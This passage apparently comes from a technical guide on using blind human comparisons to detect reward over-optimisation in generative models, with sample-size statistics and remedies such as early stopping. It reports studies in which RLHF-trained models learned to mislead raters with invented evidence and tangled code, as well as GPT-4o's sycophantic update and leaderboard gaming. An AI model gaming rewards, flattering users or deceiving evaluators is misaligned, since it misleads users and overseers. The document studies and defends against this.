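Comparing the highest-scoring outputs exposes a gamed score with fewer pairs than comparing random ones. Suppose a new flaw appears in 2% of a generator's late outputs and people always reject it. In random pairs, this lowers the late outputs' win rate from 50% to 49%, and detecting the change reliably would take almost 20,000 pairs. If outputs with the flaw get very high scores, as in the rare-exploit example, the top-scoring output in most batches of 100 will have it, and a few dozen pairs will be enough.

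*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests reading the 20 highest-scoring outputs to look for a shared pattern, such as the same opening phrase. This takes a few minutes and may identify the exploit, but it does not measure whether other people mind the pattern.

For a trained generator, raters should see random outputs as well as top-scoring pairs, because random outputs are what users will get. The top-scoring pairs give early warning of features that further training could spread.

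The later outputs need to be compared with outputs from an earlier stage of optimisation, as well as with those from the starting point. If quality rises from 0 to 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale and then falls to 1, the final outputs still beat the original ones 73% of the time, but they lose to those from the best stage equally often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends tracking the win rate against the starting model and treating a flat or falling rate as proof of exploitation. A flat rate is weaker evidence than a falling one, however. This method can reveal a peak, but it takes far more votes than comparing checkpoints directly. Suppose an early checkpoint beats the starting model 60% of the time and a late one only 50%. Detecting that drop reliably takes about 390 votes on each checkpoint, or 780 in total. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the early checkpoint should beat the late one 60%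 of the time, which a direct comparison can detect with about 194 votes.

Another option is to compare many stages of training with one another. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a starting model with checkpoints at steps 79 and 158 from three training methods, then converts the win rates to Elo scores. Elo is a chess rating system that uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. If preferences are transitive, each comparison helps place all the checkpoints on one scale.

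The stages must also be close enough together. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a training run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160, with severe oversaturation. Saving images only every 200 steps would have left none from just before the collapse. Storage is cheap, so it makes sense to save outputs often, have people judge a few widely spaced stages, and have them judge the stages in between if the win rate drops.

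### How many votes

The number of votes depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. If p is the true win rate, the number of independent pairs is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, counting false alarms in either direction (a two-sided test). The 0.842 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning that 80 out of 100 such studies would detect the difference. The last column of the table uses a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is useful when checking several checkpoints.

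| True win rate | Pairs needed at 5% | Pairs needed at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or 30% | 47 | 71 |
| 60% or 40% | 194 | 290 |
| 55% or 45% | 783 | 1,166 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Gao and colleagues gave this as their reason for using a gold scorer, since they expected small effects and needed many measurements to fit their curves. Ties also increase the number of pairs needed. If a fifth of the votes are ties, 194 decided votes require about 243 pairs.

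These numbers assume that every vote is independent. When 12 people judge the same pair of images, their votes overlap because they are all reacting to the same two images. If m people judge each pair, the votes are worth about

total votes / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two people's votes on the same pair. When the overall vote is near 50–50, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. ImageReward's annotators agreed 65% of the time, which gives a ρ of 0.3.

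*HPSv3++* reports a test with 100 prompts and 12 annotators, in which images from a generator trained on the new scorer won 77.5% of comparisons against images from one trained on HPSv3. If all the annotators judged every pair, they cast 1,200 votes. With a ρ of 0.3, these are equivalent to about 280 independent votes, so the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, rather than the 2.4 that 1,200 independent votes would give. The new scorer still clearly wins. But extra annotators would have added little, because even an unlimited number of votes on those 100 pairs would be equivalent to only 333 independent ones.

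If an experimenter can collect 300 votes, having one person judge each of 300 prompts is much better than having 12 people judge each of 25. The second design would give only as much information as about 70 votes on separate prompts. The experimenter should also divide the prompts among many raters, unless the aim is to please one particular person. Having several people judge the same small set of prompts is still useful for measuring how much they agree.

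Different outputs from the same prompt can overlap in a similar way. For a drawing program that takes no prompts, a new run of the search is the equivalent of a new prompt. A hundred drawings from the last generation of one run may all descend from the same overrated ancestor, so a hundred votes on them would mostly measure how that run happened to turn out.

### Looking at the votes more than once

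Checking the votes as they come in and stopping once the result looks clear makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real preference. Suppose people have no preference between two checkpoints, and the experimenter tests the result after 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 votes. With the usual 5% threshold at each test, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

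In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock published a correction for this. With five equally spaced looks, testing each at a stricter significance threshold of about 1.6% brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The table shows how high the win rate must be before the experimenter can stop. The thresholds for a loss are equally far below 50%.

| Votes so far | Uncorrected threshold | Pocock's threshold |
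|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| 120 | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| 180 | 57.3% | 59.0% |
| 240 | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| 300 | 55.7% | 57.0% |

A result of 64% after 60 votes would end an uncorrected study, but under Pocock's rule the voting would continue. The correction raises the maximum number of votes needed to detect a 60% win rate from 194 to about 240. The study often ends much sooner when the difference is large.

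Testing five different checkpoints with fresh votes each time is worse, because the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1% for each. This works even if the tests are not independent, for example because they share prompts.

### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. An evolutionary search improves an image for each of 300 held-out prompts over 50 generations. Every 10 generations, the experimenter saves the highest-scoring image for each prompt. One rater compares it with the reference, which is the best checkpoint so far, and another rater compares it with the original image. A tie counts as half a vote for each side.

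The experimenter fixes the decision rule in advance. With 300 votes and a 1% significance threshold, a checkpoint clearly wins if it gets at least 173 votes (57.7%) and clearly loses if it gets at most 127 (42.3%). A clear winner becomes the new reference, while a clear loss ends the search and restores the current reference. Otherwise, the search continues with the same reference.

| Generation | Average score | Reference | Win rate against reference | Better prompt match than reference | Win rate against start |
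|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | Start (score 0) | 68% | 56% | 68% |
| 20 | 1.5 | Generation 10 | 59% | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 1.9 | Generation 20 | 52% | 51% | 76% |
| 40 | 2.3 | Generation 20 | 45% | 50% | 71% |
| 50 | 2.6 | Generation 20 | 37% | 49% | 63% |

Generations 10 and 20 are clear improvements. Generation 30 is not clearly different from generation 20, so generation 20 stays as the reference. Generation 40 gets only 45% of the votes against generation 20, although its score is 0.8 higher and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 69%. The score has evidently stopped predicting preference, but the losing margin is not yet large enough to end the search.

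At generation 50, the formula predicts that the new images will get 75% of the votes. They get 37%, or 111 votes, so the experimenter stops the search and goes back to generation 20. The images still match their prompts about as well as before, so the experimenter next looks for a visual feature, such as saturation, that increased after generation 20.

Images from generation 50, the last, still beat the original images 63% of the time, so an experimenter who compared only these two sets would have reported a success.

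The whole check takes 2,700 votes, 1,500 for the decisions and 1,200 for the extra comparisons with the start. It can still miss small declines. If the true win rate at a checkpoint were 45%, 300 votes would trigger the stop only about one time in five. The true peak could also lie between two checkpoints. The experimenter could investigate this by having people judge images saved at generation 25.

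### What human raters have found

Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar check at OpenAI. They trained several language models to write summaries that an early version of their scorer would rate highly, varying the KL penalty so that some models optimised the score lightly and others very strongly. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with those the Reddit posters had written of their own posts.

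Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell further and further below what the scorer predicted, until higher scores went with worse summaries. These human judgements showed overoptimisation two years before Gao and colleagues measured it with a gold scorer. However, the labellers compared every model with the same human summaries rather than with one another, so the evidence that quality peaked and then declined is indirect. The experiment also used deliberately extreme settings. After a correction for length, people still preferred the best final model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

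The final models trained by Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer, so some of the improvement might have come from length alone. To check, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted each vote from the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then calculated the win rate for summaries of equal length. It was about 5 points lower. The same method could test how much of an image's appeal comes from brightness, for example, but it can't show whether the extra length or brightness was a real improvement.

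They also had people judge best-of-n summaries, with n as high as 2,048. They selected some with learned scorers and others with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked earlier and lower with ROUGE than with any of the learned scorers.

ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from models that had only imitated human summaries. On pairs from a model trained on human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the learned scorers still agreed with labellers on 62%. An automatic measure can therefore stop predicting human preferences as outputs improve, even if nobody is optimising for it, so an experimenter should test it again on outputs from late in training.

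Newer studies with human raters mostly compare finished systems. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), people rated answers from seven language models, and their ranking largely matched an automatic judge's. The exception was a model trained on a general-purpose reward model. People marked it down for being too wordy, a flaw the judge missed. Automatic judges tend to favour long answers.

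In *Z-Reward* (2026), raters judged images for prompts kept out of training as "good", "same" or "bad", without knowing which generator had made each one. On balance they preferred the optimised generator, which is good evidence that the training helped. But a comparison that tests only the final checkpoint cannot show whether people would have preferred an earlier one.

*CogEvol* (2026) compares a scorer's ratings of generated educational web pages with human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scorer's average was 0.54 and the human average was 0.25. If the scorer overrated every page by the same amount, a search would still select the same page, so the ranking matters more than the difference in averages. The sample includes weak pages from a small model before training and strong pages from a large one, which helps show whether the scorer rates good pages above bad ones. However, all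 128 pages came from eight prompts.

Some of the strongest recent evidence comes from comparing two methods with different scores. In Sorokin and colleagues' study, people usually found the lower-scoring SDXL images more attractive. None of these newer comparisons follows a single run through several stages, so Stiennon and colleagues' experiment remains the clearest measurement of the full rise and fall in human preference.

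### Human choice at every generation

People can do all the selecting in a search instead of checking an automatic one from time to time. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for simulated driving, running and opening a door with a robotic hand. GPT-4 wrote small programs that score a simulated car's or robot's behaviour, and each program trained one driver or robot. Evaluators watched pairs of video clips and chose the better behaviour, with ties allowed. Elo ratings based on these choices determined which programs survived, and GPT-4 combined or modified the survivors to make the next generation.

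Each of the seven generations had 16 new programs and 10 evaluators, who each judged 20 pairs, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. The clips last 30 to 40 seconds, so watching both clips in every pair, one after the other, would take 23 to 31 hours. Evaluators also compared behaviour from different generations, which put early and late programs on the same scale.

Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators for the final test, which matters because the original ones had already shaped the results. They also tested a version of the search that used a hand-written formula and automatic statistics instead of evaluators.

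| Task | Elo with human choice | Elo with automatic fitness | Implied win rate for human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 57% |
| Running | 1586 | 1514 | 60% |
| Opening a door | 1594 | 1524 | 60% |

Human choice won every time, but by a small margin. The evaluators had also ticked boxes for what was good or bad about each clip, and GPT-4 used this feedback to revise the programs, so the advantage may not come from the choices alone. Each search ran only twice.

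When people choose between the candidates themselves, the search has no learned scorer of taste to exploit, although it can still exploit the evaluators' own errors. The main drawback is how quickly the number of votes grows. Comparing every pair in Krol and McCormack's population of 26 drawings takes 325 votes per generation, or 16,250 over 50 generations. Periodic checks need the same number of votes however many candidates the search tries between them, so they are better for long searches. Human choice suits short searches with few candidates.

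### Held-out scorers as alarms

Between human checks, the experimenter can monitor every checkpoint with a held-out scorer at almost no cost. The held-out score should rise along with the score that guides the search. If the held-out score stalls or falls, the experimenter pauses the search and asks people to compare the latest outputs with earlier ones.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a training run in which a language model's rating from its own scorer rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its Elo rating from a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502. A drop of 301 points means that the gold judge would choose the earlier model's answer about 85% of the time. The paper notes that both judges are automatic, so the result does not establish that people would like the later answers less.

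A held-out scorer works best as a check if it is unlikely to share the training scorer's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained their diffusion-based scorer on part of HPSv3's data. Their held-out scorer, PickScore, is a version of CLIP trained on a different set of human choices. PickScore would be a weaker check on HPSv2, which is also a version of CLIP.

A held-out scorer can't reveal a flaw that it misses along with the optimised scorer. In Hong and colleagues' test, HPS distinguished clean images from defective ones no better than chance, so adding it as a check would not have revealed the duplicated limbs. A held-out scorer can also cause false alarms, because its score may fall when the search finds a style that people like but the scorer rates poorly.

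A held-out scorer also becomes less reliable for detecting gaming the more people use it to choose checkpoints. Someone who saves 50 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest held-out score is running a best-of-50 search against that scorer. This is only weak optimisation, but the chosen checkpoint's held-out score is no longer an independent measure.

Simple measurements can also warn of a gamed score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* tracks the length of a language model's answers and how many different three-word sequences they contain. For images, an experimenter could track brightness, line density or the number of people the prompt didn't mention. These measurements are easy to interpret, but they detect only exploits that someone has thought to measure.

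### Combining a few human votes with many automatic ones

An experimenter who can afford only a few hundred human votes may still have automatic judgements for thousands of pairs. A standard statistical method, the control variate, uses the automatic judgements to make the human estimate more precise:

estimate = human win rate + c × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on the pairs people saw)

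For example, people vote on a random 200 of 2,000 pairs and prefer the later output in 52%. An automatic judge picks the later output in 72% of the same 200 pairs and in 70% of all 2,000. The 200 pairs therefore seem slightly more favourable to the later outputs than the full set. With c = 0.3, the estimate becomes 52 + 0.3 × (70 − 72), or 51.4%. The judge's high win rates for the later outputs barely affect the estimate, because it uses only the difference between them.

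With the best choice of c, the method reduces the number of human votes needed by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between human and automatic votes. The best c equals this correlation when the two kinds of vote have equal variance. If win rates are near 50%, a judge that agrees with people on 65% of pairs has a correlation of about 0.3, which saves 9% of the human votes. Agreement of 80% gives a correlation of 0.6 and saves 36%. When a search has exploited the judge, the correlation may be close to zero, so the method saves almost no votes in the case where the experimenter most needs it. The human votes also need to come from the checkpoint being evaluated, because agreement can change during the search.

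Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the effect of selection before it happens. Their method, PACE, starts with a few hundred items that have both a proxy score and ratings from at least two people. It then calculates what would happen to the average human rating if high-scoring items became slightly more common. For a small KL divergence d, the gain is approximately

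gain = A√d + Bd

A is √2 times the correlation between scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. B describes how the gain curves as selection gets stronger, and a negative B means the gain starts to level off. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 and B is −0.3, then A is 0.71 and the predicted gain at d = 0.1 is 0.22 − 0.03, or 0.19 points.

Choi and colleagues tested this on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They used 30% of the items to calculate A and B, then predicted the gain on the rest. At d = 0.1, the average error was between 4% and 17% of the actual gain. Including B reduced the error in every dataset, but simpler methods, such as fitting a curve directly to the rated items, did about as well.

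Estimates of B are easily distorted. For the summaries, a second expert rating per item reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043. In another test, adding very high proxy scores to just 1% of the items made the estimates useless, and an exploit might produce a few extreme scores like these.

The method's biggest limitation is that it covers only weak selection. Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a divergence of d = 0.1, and even best-of-2 typically reaches about 0.19. They tried values of n from 2 to 64 on many sets of ratings, and only 4 of 2,101 cases fell within the checked range. In a separate experiment, they trained a language model and found that its gain, measured by a second model rather than by people, was only about half of what ideal selection would have achieved at the same divergence.

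PACE can therefore use a few hundred repeated ratings to help someone decide whether a scorer is worth using. It can't predict when a search will start producing things people like less. A negative B at the start means only that the first gains are slowing, and the curve may never turn down.

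## Where human judges are themselves misled

A blind vote records which output someone picked after a few seconds or minutes. The people running a search usually want to know about considered or lasting preferences, such as whether the buyer of a poster will still like it after a month on the wall, so a quick vote is also a proxy. If most people pick glaring red posters at first glance but buyers soon take them down, a search guided by quick votes will produce glaring red posters, and checking the results with more quick votes won't reveal the problem.

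Learned scorers inherit this weakness. They learn from quick choices, so they can pick up whatever misled the people who made them.

### Whose taste the votes represent

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025) tested four aesthetic scorers in a phone camera app with no shutter button. The app took a photo every second and kept it if the scorer rated it at least 10% above the average of the previous ten. In sessions of 40 to 70 minutes, twelve students with no expertise in AI walked around with the app and then discussed the results.

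The researchers also tested the scorers on AVA, a collection of over 250,000 photographs with ratings from a photography website. Model D's scores had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.47, followed by Model C's at 0.30. But seven students named C as a favourite and six named D, including four who named both. Students called C "consistent" and "understandable", while one found D "unpredictable". Twelve students are too few to show that C is better, but they did not clearly prefer D despite its clear lead on AVA.

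The students also disagreed about how selective the scorer should be. Five preferred to get too many photos and delete the bad ones, while another five wanted the app to take fewer, so no single threshold could suit both groups.

Goree and colleagues write that up to 30% of a benchmark's rankings may conflict with any given user's taste, but the earlier survey they cite measured how well average ratings predict each person's preferences. That survey, *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023), asked 165 people which of two photographs they enjoyed more, and also let them answer that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different to compare. The researchers then used the photographs' existing average ratings to predict each person's answers. The predictions were right between 28.75% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the person, and the 30% is the gap between these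 two extremes.

Even that gap could be due to chance, because each person's figure comes from only 80 pairs. If the ratings predicted everyone's answers equally well, at the overall average of 43%, the highest and lowest of 165 people would typically differ by about 30 percentage points. The gap is therefore poor evidence that average ratings suit some people better than others.

The survey gives stronger evidence that adapting a scorer to one person is hard. Goree and colleagues adjusted an existing model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 80. Average accuracy did not clearly change, but the standard deviation of accuracy across people doubled from 6.5 to 12.9 points, far more than chance would produce. The adjustment evidently improved predictions for some people and worsened them for others.

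People disagree about images, as ImageReward's annotators did, but it is hard to predict who will disagree. In the 2023 survey, age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict whether someone's choices would match the average ratings. By contrast, Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, identify education and experience with photography and art as key factors. They also find that people differ more over artworks than over photographs, so a check on drawings may need a broader panel.

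An output can also get the highest average score without being anyone's favourite. Suppose half the raters give a dense drawing 9 out of 10 and a sparse one 3, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a third drawing 7. The third drawing wins with an average of 7, against 6 for each of the others. It may be the right choice for a company that can show all its users only one picture, but it would be a poor choice for a gallery, which could hang the other two so that every visitor sees one they love.

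One artist's verdict should outweigh a crowd's average when the outputs are meant to be that artist's work. The artist in Krol and McCormack's study had already sold drawings made with the program, and a crowd that preferred other drawings would only have shown that its taste differed. The crowd's verdict matters more when an artist is guessing what other people will like. Even when only the artist's taste counts, the artist should judge blind and see some pairs twice, because there are no other raters to average out judgments made on a bad day.

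### Outputs that fool the raters

Mistakes that most raters share are harder to notice than disagreements, because they look like agreement in the votes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Raters voting on images also overlook some errors, such as missing objects.

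Wen and colleagues tested whether training would exploit such weaknesses. They used tasks with known answers so they could tell when people were wrong. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a program to solve a problem.

They trained the reading model once with a scorer built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general scorer built from public votes between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

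The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with Python experience, who had 10 minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
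|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised scorer | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general scorer | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the models got wrong both before and after training. Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct, so anyone who looked only at approval would have mistaken all three results for real progress.

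After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters noticed easily. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that often passed every test the students thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

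The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

### Would better questions or more raters help?

Wen and colleagues did not test whether a longer time limit would help the judges. It probably would in the reading task, where the answer key comes from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. For images, an experimenter could show the same pairs for five seconds and for a minute. If the later outputs win less often with the longer viewing time, part of their appeal depends on the first impression.

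Asking more people can make a shared mistake worse. If each rater independently has a 65.1% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of three will approve it 72% of the time. Before training, each rater's chance was 41.0%, and a majority of three would have approved it 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally convincing, which real ones are not, but it shows why repeat ratings help correct random slips but not errors that fool most people.

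Specific questions can make raters more consistent, as with VisionReward's yes/no questions about details. The wording also affects what people judge. When Goree, Khoo and Crandall asked which photograph people enjoyed more, 59 participants said they relied on its content, 21 on its style and 73 on both. A test of whether a search has improved a drawing's style should therefore ask about style, because raters may otherwise choose the drawing whose subject they prefer.

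Asking raters a specific question does not protect them from a persuasive output. Wen and colleagues asked raters whether an answer or program was correct, and training the model still made the raters' judgements less accurate. They suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit, but leave this for future work.

### How far the result generalises

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the training may explain much of the original result. They found that the scorers in the reading task scored each argument without access to the passage. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o rated as too little to settle the question in 86 to 89% of cases. A model with so little information has little chance of learning to answer correctly more often, but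 it can still learn to make its answers sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general scorer, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Correctness rose with the score, to about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. In another run they kept the other changes but cut the passages again. The model then learned very little, but its correctness did not fall as the score rose, unlike in the original experiment. The missing text therefore probably doesn't fully explain the original result, which may also depend on the older model or its prompt.

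Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the scorer to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting long inputs is common in this kind of training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice, although it presents the training as standard.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It does not refute the human results, since Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study, and raters did approve more wrong answers after this particular training. Chandna and colleagues also retrained only one of the three models. They found milder faults in the programming task and would be somewhat surprised if those faults explained most of the effect there.

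The disputed set-up is realistic for judgements of taste, because there is no passage to check a drawing against and a scorer can reward only the impression the drawing makes. The experiment is therefore a reasonable warning that a search can find ways to score well that also fool people, though its percentages shouldn't be applied to images.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite doubts among its own testers, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

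OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model generally looked good, though none of the tests used to decide launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

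OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

The A/B test was a weak check because, like the training, it relied on users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval with flattery would therefore do well in the test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery that pleases a user at first may become irritating or harmful when repeated daily.

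The case gives modest support for using expert panels. The experts noticed a change that didn't show up in the users' ratings, but they did not identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI gives no figures for either group. It also doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so the case can't show how much weight such doubts deserve. A direct question, such as whether the model agreed with users when it shouldn't have, might have produced a measurable result instead of a vague impression.

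OpenAI promised to let concerns of this kind block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also proposed an early trial in which volunteers could give direct feedback. OpenAI reported no evidence of how well these plans worked. The trial could collect delayed judgements if the company asked the same people for their opinion on the first day and again a week later. Neither OpenAI's account nor the studies by Wen and Goree and their colleagues included this comparison, so delayed judgement is a sensible idea that has not been tested directly.

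More feedback would not remove the differences between users. OpenAI wrote that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". An update that slightly pleases most users could still harm some others, and an average approval rating would not show that harm.

### Competing for votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also optimise for human votes directly. On Chatbot Arena, the text version of Arena's leaderboard, visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

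*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, including 27 that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the best, which is best-of-n with human voters as the scorer. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

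Part of the gain from such a search is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

The two sides disagree about how large this benefit is. Singh and colleagues' paper reports inconsistent results for the same simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the versions are assumed to vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. By the usual Elo formula, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6%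 of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

New votes remove the effect of luck, because a version that scored well by chance will not keep doing so. Arena found that the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

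The rest of the gain comes from real differences between versions, and fresh votes do not remove it. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Arena considers this kind of selection good because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if visitors' votes reflect what people want from a model in longer use. GPT-4o's update shows that a version can please people in a short test but be worse in longer use.

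The software developer Simon Willison criticised an earlier, shorter reply from Arena for avoiding this issue. He argued that letting companies test dozens of versions and publish only the winner encourages them to game the leaderboard and hides useful information about how the other versions did.

*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick "optimized for conversationality" reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025. Users were confused because the model they could use did not seem that good. This is weak evidence that the voters were misled, because the public had received a slightly different version. A fair test would have asked people to use the leaderboard version for longer and then compare it with its rivals.

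Singh and colleagues also measured what a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. They kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from none to 70%. The model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show how much the model would gain in human votes.

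For images, the closest evidence from 2026 is that Ban and colleagues' generator earned a higher rating in Arena's public voting after training on Arena's scorer. The new images may be better, so the higher rating does not show that anyone gamed the votes. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by recruiting people who had never voted on the site, giving them more time with each pair, and checking whether the generator kept its lead.

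## Correcting the search and the scorer

Once outputs from late in the search start losing blind comparisons, an experimenter can keep the scorer and search less, or repair the scorer and search again. Searching less takes little effort, but the gain is limited to what the search can find with the flawed scorer.

### Going back to the best stage

The simplest remedy is to return to the last stage of optimisation that people preferred. This requires saved outputs, or saved weights for a trained generator, and enough human votes to identify that stage.

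People should check outputs made the same way as the ones users will get. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to match the overall statistics of real photographs, measured by FID (lower is better). To save time, they trained on images made in 50 denoising steps, but their final tests used 250. FID was best after 100 training steps for the 50-step images and after 450 for the 250-step images. Someone who checked only the 50-step images would have stopped after 100 training steps, when the 250-step FID was 7.12, compared with 5.77 after 450.

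The 250-step FID also worsened between steps 50 and 100 before improving again. A rule that stopped when FID first worsened would have missed the best stage. FID is not a human judgement, but human votes could also worsen and then improve.

A model can monitor training between human checks. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, warn that training is hard to rescue once exploitation is obvious. They collected images showing early damage from each scorer and had a vision-language model summarise the signs. GPT-4o then looked for these signs at fixed intervals during training. When it found them, the program dropped the scorer responsible and went back to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images, and each check cost $0.015. Its instructions describe damage already seen, so it could miss a new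 kind.

Stopping early cannot help if the scorer is misleading from the start, because the best stage may then be the original generator.

### Limiting how far the outputs move

With a KL penalty, training uses this score for each output:

penalised score = score − β × log(new probability / original probability)

With β = 0.2, an output that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.92 points. With β = 0.01, it loses 0.05.

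In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a single scorer and needed a penalty weight (β) of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation. The penalty noticeably reduced the final quality, as measured by a larger gold scorer. Limiting distance usually has this effect because it restricts good changes as well as bad ones. MIRA, which limits how much an image can change, kept only 8% of the gain in aesthetic score. A penalty also leaves the scorer's errors in place, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping.

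Another option is to choose at random among the top candidates instead of always taking the winner. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2016 and called it quantilisation. If the search picks at random from the best tenth of outputs, no output can become more than 10 times as likely as it was without the search, however high its score.

In Gans's example, where 2% of outputs exploit the scorer, best-of-100 selects an exploit 87% of the time. Choosing at random from the top 10 of those 100 reduces this to about 20% and raises average quality from 0.47 to 0.80. But plain best-of-10 does slightly better with a tenth of the images, selecting an exploit 18% of the time with an average quality of 0.81. In this example, random choice is useful only if the 100 candidates already exist. It would also help little in the last generation of an evolutionary search if most of the population had inherited the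 same exploit.

The argument for random choice is mathematical. Coste and colleagues did not test it, so it is unclear how it compares with the other remedies.

### One round of retraining

Retraining tries to remove the error itself by collecting human votes on the outputs that the scorer overrated. One round could work like this:

1. Run the search until late outputs begin to lose to earlier ones.
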